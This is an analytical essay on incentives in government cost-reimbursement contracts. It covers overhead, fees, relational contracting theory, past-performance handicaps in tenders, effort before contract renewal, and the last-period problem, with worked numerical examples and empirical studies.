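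**Overhead.** A company has to pay for its headquarters, plant and support staff whether or not it wins a particular contract. Under cost reimbursement, the government repays a share of these fixed costs along with the cost of the work. If a company has $100 million of overhead and one contract covers 30 per cent of it, losing that contract means finding $30 million elsewhere or making cuts. That could easily exceed the lost fee, and it fits the Logistics Management Institute's finding that contractors want enough work to cover their fixed costs. Overhead matters much less at Brookhaven, where the government owns the laboratory and keeps paying for it under any contractor.

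An extension helps a contractor keep its skilled staff. Without one, a missile company between contracts must find other work for its engineers, pay them to wait, or let them go and risk not getting them back. The Logistics Management Institute also found that contractors had this motive. It is again weaker at a government-owned laboratory, where most of the workforce usually stays with the site when the contractor changes.

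**Prestige and access to facilities** probably matter more than overhead to an organisation that runs a laboratory. A university can use its role in a famous laboratory to attract researchers, and losing the contract would be a public embarrassment. But concern for prestige mainly motivates a contractor to prevent failures that outsiders can see. The company that worried about television cameras had a strong reason to prevent a crash on the launch pad, but less reason to report a fault that nobody else had noticed.

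There is less evidence that contractors value an extension for access to facilities. The survey by Hunt and colleagues did not include access among its nine goals, and outside scientists can already apply to use many of the large machines at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Without an extension, the contractor would lose only whatever advantage it gets from managing them.

Government work can also bring steadier profits. Boll reproduces figures from S. L. Carroll's 1972 study of seven aircraft makers between 1957 and 1966. The three that worked mainly for the government earned an average return on shareholders' equity of 15.6 per cent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2 percentage points. The four that also built airliners averaged 9.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 10. A company that values steady income would discount future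 fees at a lower rate, making an extension worth more. The sample is small, though, and some of the companies lost heavily on airliners in those years.

The fee and all these benefits count only to the extent that the contractor could not get them elsewhere. A company that can quickly move its managers to equally good work loses little when a contract ends, even if the contract was valuable while it lasted.

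### Do contractors accept less profit to stay?

If contractors valued these other benefits highly, they might accept lower profits than companies that sell to private customers. The survey offers some support for this, as larger companies and those with a greater share of government business were willing to accept lower rates of profit on their sales. But Hunt and colleagues explained this differently. Large government contractors often had favourable cash flow and so needed less profit, and they may have become used to the rates they had earned before.

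Studies of actual profits disagree about whether defence work is more profitable than other work. Boll's table covers thirteen studies from 1958 to 1983. Five found defence more profitable, two found it less profitable, five found little difference or no evidence of excessive profits, and one found higher profits in the 1950s and lower ones in the 1960s. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer compared three defence industries with all of manufacturing in 1962, and Boll lists their result as "generally higher" profits in defence. GAO found defence about as profitable as other work in 1971 but much more profitable in 1986. Boll attributes the disagreement to differences in the companies, years and measures that researchers chose.

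High average profits would be consistent with Scherer's later conclusion that formula-based incentives were too weak to change contractors' behaviour. A company can earn a great deal from government work even if little of its profit depends on this year's performance. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, was also sceptical about manipulating profit incentives, and no more hopeful about monitoring contractors' progress.

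### Contractors who do respond to fee

The same survey contains evidence that profit matters. Four companies called a high profit essential, 19 called it desirable, and two were indifferent. When 22 companies ranked the uses of profit, growth came first with an average rank of 2.46, and paying shareholders and attracting capital came a close second at 2.54. A company that depends on investors cannot ignore its fee for long, even if its engineers care little about profit.

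Small companies seem to care more about the rate of profit than large ones do. In a comparison by Hunt and colleagues, the five smallest companies all put the top of the acceptable range for profit at about 15 per cent of sales after tax, while the large companies put it between 6 and 12 per cent. A small company may have few other contracts and little prospect of a big production order, so the fee makes up more of what it gains from the work.

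Fees may also affect behaviour in ways that final costs do not show. Fisher (1968), in *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience*, did not attribute the savings he examined to the incentives, but he allowed that such contracts might make both the government and the contractor more cost-conscious. The Nash & Cibinic Report's *Contracting Process Inertia* (2022), a commentary on a planned NASA contract, expected the winner to gladly do whatever NASA asked, and more, to earn award fee, a good performance rating and options. This is a practitioner's expectation, and it does not separate the effect of the fee from that of the prospect of further work.

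In *Award Fees and Their Relationship to Contract Success*, Sherman and Lipscomb (2015) tested the connection on seven contracts from a Navy command, six of them successful. On the successful contracts, companies with higher award fees also had better performance ratings, but the sample was too small for the result to be statistically significant. Even in a larger sample, fees and ratings could rise together without the fee having changed anyone's work, because officials judge both.

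Whether a fee influences conduct also depends on who inside the company notices it. In about three-quarters of the companies in the NASA survey, managers did not expect staff below the first level of supervision to know what type of contract they were working on. NNSA concluded in 2022 that award fee did not motivate staff. Managers have more reason to care about the fee because their pay may depend on it. One major electronics company gave its top two levels of management yearly bonuses based on company earnings and individual contributions.

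A manager with such a bonus has a personal stake in this year's fee, but may have changed jobs before an extension earned today brings in any money. Even so, Hunt and colleagues found no real sign that bonuses were tied to the incentives in individual contracts. In a large company, losing one contract's fee might barely change the earnings that a manager's bonus depends on.

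## When the prospect of future business keeps a contractor to its promises

Manufacturers relied on the hope of repeat orders long before any agency wrote an award term. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963), a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He asked when companies planned their deals carefully and when they used the law to enforce them. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery.

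### Business without the courts

Some deals had elaborate contracts, such as the 400-page one that more than 100 lawyers drew up for the sale of the Empire State Building. On routine orders, however, companies often failed to agree on terms, because buyer and seller each sent a form with its own conditions on the back and seldom read the other's. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders and found no agreement on terms, or no binding contract, in 75 per cent of those from 1953 and about 60 per cent of those from 1956. The company was taking a real risk, since it could not salvage packaging once it had printed a customer's design on it.

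The law mattered even less once something went wrong. A buyer that cancels an order legally owes the seller its expenses and lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to pay only major expenses, such as scrapped steel. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers had been through a trial over a contract. One purchasing agent said that you don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

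Much of the pressure to keep promises came from the hope of future orders rather than from the courts. Some buyers sent a supplier's top managers a report card on its performance. Salesmen and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers, so a company that did poor work for one customer could lose orders from others. Buyers had reason to behave well too, because in a shortage they would need the supplier's goodwill.

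Companies did write detailed contracts when the work was long and complex, or when a failure could do great harm. Macaulay expected airlines to do so when they bought aircraft. Companies also went to court when they had no future business with the other side to protect. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer for cancelling its franchise.

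Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. A bigger problem for anyone hiring a weapons laboratory is that they can't test its safety culture the way Macaulay's manufacturers could usually test a product to see whether it was what they had ordered. His companies would probably also have wanted a detailed contract for work as complex, lengthy and dangerous as running such a laboratory. His interviews are good evidence that repeat business can replace lawsuits when the buyer can easily see a breach, but little evidence of what happens when breaches are hard to see.

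The legal scholar Ian Macneil treated contracts as relationships, most famously in *The New Social Contract* (1980). He argued that the written terms are only part of what governs an exchange, because the parties also follow shared norms, such as reciprocity and a willingness to adjust when circumstances change. These norms may keep a contractor honest even when cheating would be profitable, but they don't show how much temptation a relationship can withstand, which economists have tried to work out.

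### The largest temptation a contractor will resist

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler published an early version of the economic argument in 1981. *Public Procurement with Unverifiable Quality* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2016) summarises it as saying that the buyer does best to promise the contractor a rent, which is profit above what the contractor could earn elsewhere, and threaten to end the relationship if the contractor cheats. A contractor that cheats then puts that profit at risk.

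A simple condition shows how large the rent must be. Suppose a contractor that keeps its promises gains *v* each year from staying on, compared with its next best use of the same people and money. It could save *c* this year by skipping some of the promised safety work, and this saving is the temptation. The buyer sees the breach with probability *p* and, if it does, ends the relationship with probability *r* (in the Brookhaven calculations, *r* was the discount rate). The discount factor *d* is the value today of one dollar a year from now. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, it is 1 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.93.

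If the relationship ends, the contractor loses *v* next year and every year after that. In today's money, the loss is:

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*

This sum is the continuation value, or what the contractor expects to gain from the relationship going on. A contractor that cheats loses it with probability *r* × *p*, so it will keep its promise if:

*c* ≤ *r* × *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*

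Suppose that *v* is $10 million, *d* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, and the continuation value is $90 million. If the buyer dismisses every contractor it catches, *r* is 1, and the contractor will keep its promise unless it would gain more than $45 million by breaking it. If the buyer dismisses only one in five of those it catches, *r* is 0.2 and the limit falls to $9 million. A contractor that could save $20 million by skipping the safety work would therefore do the work only for the stricter buyer.

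The limit is the same for a contractor that plans to cheat every year, because it collects the saving more often but also risks dismissal more often. The formula assumes that the relationship could otherwise continue indefinitely, so it overstates what the contractor stands to lose when the contract has a maximum length or may soon end for other reasons.

Because *r* and *p* are multiplied together, a buyer that catches 10 per cent of breaches and always dismisses the contractor deters as much as one that catches 50 per cent and dismisses the contractor in a fifth of those cases. Better inspection is therefore worth much less to a lenient buyer. If the chance of seeing a breach rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the limit rises by $36 million for a buyer that dismisses every contractor it catches, but by only $7.2 million for one that dismisses one in five.

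### Why the contractor has to earn more than it could elsewhere

If the contractor could earn just as much elsewhere, *v* and the limit are both zero, no matter how good the inspectors are or how strict the buyer is.

The same condition also shows how much a buyer must offer. If the temptation is $20 million and *d* and *p* are unchanged, a buyer that dismisses every contractor it catches must leave the contractor at least $4.4 million a year better off than it would be elsewhere. A buyer that dismisses only a fifth of those it catches must offer at least $22.2 million a year, five times as much. The fee need not cover the whole amount, because prestige and follow-on sales also count if the contractor would lose them along with the contract.

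A public buyer uses competitive bidding to bring the price down to cost, but the better this works, the less the winner has to lose if it is dismissed. An auditor who sees a contractor earning more than its rivals would accept may reasonably call the extra profit waste, even though that profit may be what makes the threat of dismissal effective.

### The buyer's own promises

In Klein and Leffler's argument, only the contractor has something at stake. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, look back on their 1989 paper of the same title, which showed that the buyer's stake matters too. In their model, no court can verify the quality of the supplier's work. The buyer commits to a basic payment, the supplier chooses how well to work, and the buyer then decides whether to pay the promised bonus. If they deal only once, the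 buyer will not pay the bonus, and the supplier, knowing this, makes no effort.

Repeated dealing can make honesty worthwhile for both sides, but the contractor's share of the future gains may be too small to keep it honest. Suppose the relationship produces a joint gain of $10 million a year after all costs and payments, with $2 million going to the contractor and $8 million to the buyer. The discount factor is again 0.9, and the buyer sees every breach. Doing the work properly costs the contractor $60 million a year. Its future gains are worth only $18 million, so the threat of losing them would not be enough to make it do the work properly.

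If those yearly gains include a $50 million bonus, which the buyer pays after seeing good work, neither side has a reason to cheat. The contractor would save $60 million by cutting corners but lose $68 million in bonus and future gains. The buyer would keep $50 million by breaking its promise to pay but lose future gains worth $72 million.

MacLeod and Malcomson's central result is that only the sum of the two sides' future gains has to cover the temptation. Here the gains total $90 million, which is enough to cover the $60 million temptation. Payments between the parties shift the gains between them without changing the total. A contractor can therefore have good incentives with a small rent, as long as the buyer has a lot to lose and the contractor trusts it to pay.

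An award fee resembles this bonus in some ways, since the government alone decides how much the contractor has earned. If an agency gave unfairly low ratings to save money, the fee would soon stop motivating contractors. But the official who gives the rating does not personally keep the savings or bear the later loss, so the agency may not weigh them as the buyer in the model does.

The kind of reward that works depends partly on whether workers or jobs are scarce. MacLeod and Malcomson later considered a labour market in which people seek the most efficient arrangement. If there are more workers than jobs, the workers earn more than they could elsewhere and fear dismissal. Employers have to use bonuses instead when there are more jobs than workers, because a dismissed worker finds another job immediately. By the same reasoning, if a leading AI lab is one of only a few suppliers and has many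 other customers, a government that wants to hire it would do better to rely on discretionary fees than on the threat of dismissal.

### Threats the buyer may not want to carry out

With an extension, the buyer has to convince the contractor that it will be kept if it does well and dropped if it does badly. The threat to drop it is hard to believe if dismissal would hurt the buyer too. MacLeod and Malcomson point out that a breach cannot be undone, and both sides may gain by forgiving it and carrying on. But if the contractor expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it, and *r* in the condition above falls.

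The economist Eric van Damme proposed a solution in 1989. After a breach, the parties keep working together on terms that give all the future gain to the injured side. In the $10 million example, the contractor would keep working but earn no more than it could elsewhere, which would hurt it as much as dismissal. The buyer would be better off punishing the contractor this way than forgiving the breach, and would not have to find a replacement. The solution works when both sides are indifferent to risk, but may fail when one of them is risk-averse. A public buyer, however, can impose worse terms only if the contract allows them.

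A contractor deciding whether to believe a promised reward has to judge how much the buyer values the relationship, but it may not know what the buyer's alternatives are. Halac (2012) studied this problem in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*. A buyer with the bargaining power has a reason to understate its alternatives, because a contractor that thinks the buyer needs it will believe the promise of a large bonus and work hard, and the buyer can then refuse to pay. If the contractor has the bargaining power, the buyer instead has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives to get a better deal. Contractors therefore have grounds to doubt an agency both when it calls them indispensable and when it says it could easily replace them.

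The people who made a promise may also leave. *Introducing relational contracting*, a guide from the University of Oxford's GO Lab research centre, lists staff turnover among the obstacles to this approach, because trust between organisations depends on relationships between individuals. A contractor that trusted one official to remember its good work has to build that trust again with the official's successor.

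When both sides have enough to lose, cooperation is possible, but each must also expect it of the other. The models allow many outcomes, including one in which each side cheats because it expects the other to. MacLeod and Malcomson describe experiments in which Jordi Brandts and MacLeod recommended to players how to play a game. In complex games with several stages, players often departed from the recommendation, even though following it would have been in their interest if the others did too.

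### When the buyer may be mistaken

The discussion so far has assumed that the buyer may miss a breach but never sees one that did not happen. In practice, a careful laboratory can have an accident, and a careless one can go years without any. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) brought this kind of uncertainty into the theory. In one version of the model, as MacLeod and Malcomson summarise it, the buyer sees the results but not the effort behind them. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is then a single bonus for any result above a cutoff. The parties can credibly promise only a limited amount of money, so they should spend it on results that are more likely after good work than after bad.

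The Brookhaven clause has the same structure, since the contractor earns a full year if it reaches the required scores and nothing if it falls just short. Levin's result gives some support for such a sharp cutoff, but it doesn't show that 3.5 is the right score at which to set it.

Mistaken dismissals do surprising damage to incentives. Suppose that a contractor that keeps its promise still has a 10 per cent chance each year of being wrongly judged to have broken it. Call this chance *f*. Being honest now makes dismissal less likely by only *p* − *f*, and the future is worth less because the contractor may lose the contract anyway. The condition becomes:

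*c* ≤ *r* × (*p* − *f*) × *d* × *v* ÷ (1 − *d* + *d* × *r* × *f*)

With the earlier figures, the limit falls from $45 million to about $19 million for a buyer that always dismisses, and from $9 million to about $6 million for one that dismisses one in five. The strict buyer still deters more cheating in this example, but it would wrongly dismiss an honest contractor about once every ten years.

A buyer that almost never refuses an extension has the opposite problem, because a little more effort hardly changes a contractor's chances of renewal. Albano and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Dalen, Moen and Riis in which a third party ranks quality imperfectly and the supplier's reward is a chance of renewal. In that model, the incentive is strongest when the buyer renews half the contracts. Few buyers of complex services could do this, since replacing half of all contractors would be very costly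 where a handover takes months.

### How a fee formula can help or hurt

A buyer need not choose between formal and informal incentives. Suppose that a contractor caught in a breach always loses its $10 million fee for the year and also has a one-in-five chance of losing a contract worth another $90 million. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the expected loss is:

0.5 × ($10 million + 0.2 × $90 million) = $14 million

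The contractor stands to lose $14 million by breaking its promises, $5 million from the lost fee and $9 million from the risk of dismissal. It would keep them unless it could gain more than $14 million by breaking them. If it risked only dismissal, that threshold would be $9 million.

This calculation assumes that the fee leaves the rest of the relationship unchanged. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed why it may not. They studied firms that pay people partly by a formula based on an objective measure, which a court can enforce, and partly by judgement, which depends on the firm keeping its word. A good enough formula can make every informal promise impossible to sustain, because a firm that breaks its word can fall back on the formula and lose little. This applies even to a promise that would have led to the best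 possible outcome without the formula.

MacLeod and Malcomson's sum can illustrate the effect. Suppose again that an informal understanding brings buyer and contractor a joint gain of $10 million a year, and that without it they would part. If the discount factor is 0.9 and every breach is visible, the understanding holds as long as the temptation to break it is no more than $90 million. Now suppose that a new fee formula could bring them $7 million a year by itself. If the understanding breaks down, they will carry on under the formula and lose only $3 million a year, so the largest temptation at which the understanding still holds falls to $27 million.

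A formula can also strengthen the understanding. Baker and colleagues found that in some circumstances a more accurate objective measure leads the firm to put more weight on judgement, because the measure makes the relationship more valuable and the firm then has more to lose by breaking a promise. In some cases neither kind of incentive is profitable alone, but the two together are. Suppose that a formula rewards speed and would do more harm than good if nobody looked after safety. Combined with an informal understanding about safety, it raises the joint gain from $10 million to $12 million a year. The parties would still separate if the understanding broke down, so they now have $12 million a year to lose, and the limit rises to $108 million.

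The better the parties could manage with the formula alone, the more likely it is to weaken the understanding between them. A detailed plan for routine services, such as the one with 188 criteria in Edwards's survey, might let an agency get by without much trust. A fee tied to progress on a weapon's schedule could not replace an understanding about reporting near misses, so it is less likely to weaken that understanding in this way. A large fee could still draw effort away from safety.

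Written terms may also change how people treat each other. Some of Macaulay's businessmen complained that a carefully worked-out contract brought performance only "to the letter of the contract" and signalled a lack of trust. GO Lab, by contrast, advises buyers to define their goals tightly, and reports that practitioners and researchers have found that a strong formal contract helps set the tone for cooperation. The two views are compatible if the contract states the aim precisely and leaves room to decide how to reach it, but it is hard to state the aim precisely when quality is unverifiable.

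### Punishing a contractor in the next tender

A public buyer that must open each contract to competition cannot just return to a contractor it trusts, but it can let past performance affect who wins the next contract. In a model by Albano and colleagues, two firms repeatedly bid for the same kind of project, and quality is unverifiable. If a firm delivers poor quality, the buyer adds a handicap to that firm's price in later tenders. The firm with the lower total wins and receives the price it bid, without the handicap.

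In one of the paper's numerical examples, skipping quality saves a firm 1. Each firm's basic cost in each tender is equally likely to be low or high, and the two differ by 6, say 10 and 16. If firm A's cost is low and firm B's is high, B would lose money by bidding below 17 with quality included. A wins at just under 17, spends 11 and earns 6. This happens in a quarter of tenders. In the rest A earns nothing, because either the firms have equal costs and compete the profit away or B has the advantage. A's average profit is therefore 1.5 per tender.

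Suppose A has cheated and now carries a handicap of 3. It no longer has a reason to supply quality, so its cost is only 10, but it must bid under 14 to beat B's 17. It earns 4 where it used to earn 6. A has the cost advantage in a quarter of tenders, so it loses an average of 0.5 per tender. The first 1 of the handicap cancels what A saves by leaving out quality, so only the remaining 2 reduces its profit. A handicap smaller than the saving would not deter A from cheating.

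The earlier condition now applies with *p* and *r* both equal to 1, and with the average loss per tender in place of *v*. With a handicap of 7 or more, A can never win, so the buyer has in effect excluded it. The table shows how far smaller handicaps can serve the same purpose as exclusion. The last column assumes that the firm values the future almost as highly as the present.

| Handicap | Average loss per later tender | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating, if the handicap is permanent | Fewest tenders a temporary handicap must cover |
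|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

The discount factor here runs from one tender to the next, so longer contracts lower it and the agency needs a much harsher punishment. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, the factor is about 0.68 if tenders are five years apart, and a permanent handicap of 3 is just sufficient. If tenders are ten years apart, the factor is 0.46, and the only handicap in the table that would work is the one that excludes the firm.

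In the model, the buyer avoids some of the cost of Klein and Leffler's rent because the low-cost firm already earns a profit from its cost advantage, and the fear of losing that profit is enough to make it deliver quality. The buyer pays no more than it would if quality were verifiable. If the two firms always had the same costs, neither would earn a profit for the handicap to take away. An earlier version, *"Relational" Procurement Contracts* (2011), assumed that the buyer knew both firms' costs and that one firm was always cheaper. Under those assumptions, an open tender with a handicap could reproduce the result of a freely negotiated long-term contract, in which the buyer pays more than the contractor's cost.

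Using the handicap costs the buyer money. If both firms have low costs and neither has a handicap, competition brings the price down to 11. With a handicap of 3 on A, B can charge almost 13, because A would have to bid below 10 to beat it. Albano and colleagues assume that the buyer cannot back out of the punishment and that it observes quality perfectly. They suggest that a buyer that might be wrong about quality would prefer the smallest handicap that still deters cheating.

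US agencies have more room to apply the idea than European ones. Under the ratings system described earlier, a US agency can count past performance when it compares bids. Under the 2014 European Union directive that Albano and colleagues discuss, a buyer can use past performance only to exclude a company from bidding, and only if significant or persistent failings in an earlier contract led to early termination, damages or a similar penalty. By then the failings are usually provable, so the European rule offers little help with quality that the buyer can see but not prove.

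### The risk of favouritism

An official who can punish a company for failings that nobody can prove can also punish it for no good reason, or overlook a friend's failings. Macaulay's interviews show how easily repeat business leads to favoritism. Salesmen took purchasing agents to dinner and gave them Christmas presents. A buyer's engineers might return a supplier's help by "drafting specifications which only the seller can meet". Two private companies may regard this as part of a good relationship, but in a public purchase it would evade competition.

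Honest cooperation between a buyer and a contractor can look corrupt from outside. GO Lab describes 31 British social-service projects whose providers had to change their work when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In 21 of them, the parties temporarily switched to a different payment arrangement, at short notice and with little paperwork. GO Lab presents this as an example of what trust can achieve, but an auditor might struggle to distinguish it from a favour. The guide warns that relational contracting can resemble collusion, and that a rival can damage the relationship just by alleging corruption.

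The handicap model limits the buyer's discretion because the buyer must set the size of the punishment before anyone bids and apply the same one to both firms. Albano and colleagues connect this with the duty of public buyers to treat companies equally. Making the same promise to all contractors may also motivate them more. In research on employers, Levin found that commitments to a whole workforce can strengthen motivation, although they are harder to change than separate agreements with individuals or groups.

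Even with rules set in advance, someone has to judge whether the work was poor, and a corrupt official could misjudge it on purpose. One safeguard is to separate the people who punish contractors from those who buy from them. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a committee with a staff of about ten examines proposals to exclude contractors, establishes the facts and makes a recommendation to another official. This makes it harder to exclude a company out of spite and gives contractors more reason to believe that good work will protect them.

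But the committee, like a court, needs evidence, which is scarcest for unverifiable quality. If it acts on only one in five lapses in such quality, *r* falls to 0.2, and the contractor in the base example will resist temptations only up to $9 million, rather than $45 million.

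## How contract length and approaching expiry change effort

The condition for resisting temptation is the same every year, but contractors often do better work when a renewal decision is close. *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2013) gives the example of an Italian university canteen whose caterer had a five-year contract expiring in December 2006. The caterer served overcooked pasta until that November, when the food suddenly improved. The university renewed the contract, and by the end of January the food was as bad as before.

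### Why effort rises before a renewal

In Iossa and Rey's model, a contractor works for two years, and buyers then compete to hire it for a third. The contractor is equally likely to start strong or weak. A strong contractor does good work without special effort, while a weak one does poor work unless it pays for an improvement, such as hiring a better chef. A weak contractor that pays for an improvement has the same prospects for the following year as a strong contractor. Ability stays the same from one year to the next with probability *m* and otherwise switches, perhaps because technology has changed.

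Quality is unverifiable, so the contractor earns nothing extra for good work during the contract. In the third year, it is paid what buyers then expect its work to be worth. The contractor's ability changes over time, so its recent work is the better guide to it. In the model, once buyers have seen the second year's work, they learn nothing more from the first year's.

Let *g* be the difference in value between a year of good work and a year of poor work. A weak contractor that pays for an improvement in the second year will be strong in the third with probability *m*, compared with 1 − *m* if it does nothing. At the time it decides, the improvement is therefore worth:

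*d* × (2*m* − 1) × *g*

If *m* is 0.9, *g* is $10 million and the discount factor *d* is 0.9, this comes to $7.2 million, and the contractor will pay for any improvement that costs less.

In the first year, the same contractor prefers to wait. Suppose the improvement costs $5 million. A weak contractor that does nothing has a 90 per cent chance of still being weak in the second year and having to pay then. Paying in the first year cuts that chance to 10 per cent, which saves an average of $4 million in the second year. That saving is worth $3.6 million in today's money, less than the $5 million cost. On average, half of contractors do good work in the first year and all of them do in the second.

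The contrast is smaller if each further improvement costs more than the one before, because the contractor then makes some improvements in the first year, though more in the second. The pattern also holds when a government agency is the only buyer, provided that the contractor earns more when the agency expects better work from it. The agency must therefore be free to consider past quality that it cannot prove.

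Improvements that cut costs follow the opposite pattern. The contractor has reason to start them early, because it benefits from lower costs straight away and because an agency that sees low costs near the end of one contract may offer less for the next.

### When a longer contract strengthens the incentive

Iossa and Rey then model an endless series of contracts, each lasting *n* years. The contractor still pays for improvements only in the final year of each contract, so longer contracts make improvements rarer but also make the contractor willing to spend more on each one.

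With one-year contracts, a buyer that expected the contractor to fix every weakness each year would ignore a poor record, and the contractor would have no reason to fix anything. In equilibrium, it therefore leaves some weaknesses alone, however cheap they are to fix. With five-year contracts, an improvement made just before renewal raises the expected quality of the next four years, in which the contractor would not otherwise have improved. If *x* stands for *d* × (2*m* − 1), a weak contractor is certain to improve before renewal when the cost is no more than:

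*g* × (*x* + *x*² + … + *x*^(*n* − 1)) ÷ (1 − *x*^*n*)

The sum covers every year of the next contract except the last. Dividing by 1 − *x*^*n* adds what the contractor saves on later improvements. The table keeps *g* at $10 million and *d* at 0.9.

| Contract length | Highest cost, if ability carries over with probability 0.9 | Highest cost, if it carries over with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
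| 1 year | $0 | $0 |
| 2 years | $15.0 million | $23.6 million |
| 3 years | $19.8 million | $31.3 million |
| 4 years | $22.0 million | $35.1 million |
| 5 years | $23.3 million | $37.3 million |

The best contract length in the model is the shortest one at which the contractor is certain to improve, because anything longer only delays the next improvement. For an improvement that costs $20 million, the best length is four years if ability carries over with probability 0.9, but only two if the probability is 0.95. Shorter contracts are better when improvements last, because a shorter term is enough to make the contractor improve and the buyer can get improvements more often.

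In Albano and colleagues' model of repeated tenders, longer contracts had the opposite effect, because they postponed the punishment for poor quality. A firm in that model can deliver quality whenever it likes and saves money by not doing so, whereas Iossa and Rey's contractor has to become better at the work. The tender model therefore fits a laboratory that skips an inspection, while Iossa and Rey's better suits one that has never built a good system for reporting near misses.

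### Effort for show

A contractor may also have a cheaper way to impress the buyer. The caterer could ask its present chef to spend more time in the kitchen for a few weeks, which would improve the food but not the chef's skills. The 2010 version of *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* calls this "window-dressing" and concludes that it crowds out productive investment late in a contract but encourages such investment early on.

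In the published model, extra effort and a real improvement look the same to the buyer just before renewal, so the contractor chooses the cheaper one. But a contractor that expects to make an extra effort later can avoid some of that cost by improving now. With the figures used above, it prefers a real improvement in the first year as long as this costs less than 1.72 times as much as the extra effort. If the extra effort costs $3 million, the contractor will pay up to about $5.2 million for a real improvement.

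Good work shortly before a renewal is therefore weaker evidence of a good contractor than it looks. A laboratory expecting a decision on its contract could pay overtime to clear a backlog of safety checks without fixing what caused it. Officials could guard against this by giving earlier years a fixed weight in the decision, although they would then rely partly on older information.

### What happened around real renewals

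Iossa and Rey collect several cases that fit their prediction. Kevin Stiroh found that professional basketball players in the 1980s and 1990s played better in the year before signing a multi-year contract and worse afterwards. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because teams are more likely to offer long contracts to players who have just had an unusually good year. In a comparison of 1,102 French local authorities in 2001, water prices were lower where contracts were close to expiry. The comparison was between different contracts at one time, so it does not show that any operator lowered its prices as renewal approached.

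*Investment, Reprocurement and Franchise Contract Length in the British Railway Industry* (Affuso and Newbery, 2000) examines investment in trains after the privatisation of British Rail. Theory suggested that short franchises would discourage investment, but competition for the next franchise could give companies a reason to delay it until just before the contest. According to Iossa and Rey, voluntary investment by the 25 passenger operators between 1997 and 2000 rose towards the end of their contracts. This rise may only reflect delay, with passengers getting new trains later than they otherwise would have.

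The most detailed evidence comes from French city buses. In *Contract Renewal as an Incentive Device*, Gautier and Yvrande-Billon (2013) followed 111 urban networks between 1995 and 2002 (664 yearly observations). They left out cities with a metro or tramway, towns with fewer than 20,000 people, and networks run by a public administration. Cities had to hold a new competition about every six years. Half of the competitions attracted only one bidder, and the incumbent kept the contract in 85 of 99.

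Gautier and Yvrande-Billon estimated a cost frontier, the lowest cost at which an operator could run a given number of bus-kilometres. They allowed for wages and other prices, the length of the network, traffic speed, and the size and age of the fleet. Their method divides an operator's distance from the frontier into random variation and inefficiency. An inefficiency score of 1.05 means the operator's costs are 5 per cent higher than necessary.

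The private operators worked under three types of contract. Cost-plus contracts reimbursed the operator's costs and paid a fixed fee. Gross-cost contracts paid a fixed sum, so the operator kept any savings. Net-cost contracts paid a fixed sum and also let the operator keep the fares.

| Time left on the contract | Cost-plus | Gross-cost | Net-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years or more | 1.020 | 1.068 | 1.096 |
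| 6 to 7 years | 1.023 | 1.037 | 1.057 |
| 3 to 4 years | 1.019 | 1.022 | 1.048 |
| Under 2 years | 1.018 | 1.019 | 1.040 |

Excess costs fell by about 5 percentage points over the life of a gross-cost contract and by nearly 6 over a net-cost one. Most of the fall came early, which suggests that operators mainly sought savings they could keep. The early drop may also be partly an artefact, because contracts averaged about six years and only unusually long ones could have had seven or more years left. Over the last six to seven years before expiry, excess costs fell by a little under 2 points under both types.

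The cost-plus operators provide the cleanest test, because renewal was their only reason to cut costs. Gautier and Yvrande-Billon expected them to work harder as expiry approached, but the change was tiny and not statistically significant. These operators had little room to improve, since their costs stayed only about 2 per cent above the frontier. Gautier and Yvrande-Billon see this as a sign that the prospect of renewal kept private companies efficient. They contrast private companies with those majority-owned by the city, which kept 21 of 22 contracts. On cost-plus terms, the city-owned companies had costs about 13 per cent above the frontier and became less efficient as their contracts went on. But they differed from private companies in more than the risk of losing a contract, so renewal may not explain the gap.

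A weapons laboratory also works on cost-reimbursement terms, so the weakest of these results is the most relevant to it. The study measured cost, which an operator can cut by spending less on maintenance or safety.

### The last-period problem

The prospect of renewal motivates a contractor only while both sides expect more business. When they expect the relationship to end, the contractor has less to lose by breaking its promises, which is called the last-period problem.

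Suppose both sides know the contract ends in five years and that they will never deal with each other again. In the fifth year, the contractor has no future business to protect, so it skips the safety work. The buyer expects this and won't pay extra that year for care it won't get. Skipping the work in the fourth year therefore loses the contractor nothing in the fifth, so it skips the work then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the two sides don't cooperate even in the first.

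A public contract can slow this unravelling by fixing the final year's fee in advance. In the earlier example, the contractor gains $10 million a year from staying, and the buyer sees half of all breaches and dismisses the contractor for any it sees. If the contractor is sure of its $10 million in every remaining year unless the buyer dismisses it, it will resist a breach worth up to $18.4 million when it has five more years to come. The limit falls to $4.5 million with one more year to come and to zero in the final year.

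With an uncertain end, neither side can point to a final year and reason backwards from it. Suppose that the relationship survives from one year to the next with probability *s*, whatever the contractor does. A dollar of next year's gain is then worth *d* × *s* today instead of *d*, and the condition becomes:

*c* ≤ *r* × *p* × *ds*/(1 − *ds*) × *v*

| Chance of surviving to the next year (*s*) | Largest temptation the contractor resists |
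|---|---|
| 1 | $45 million |
| 0.9 | $21.3 million |
| 0.8 | $12.9 million |
| 0.5 | $4.1 million |

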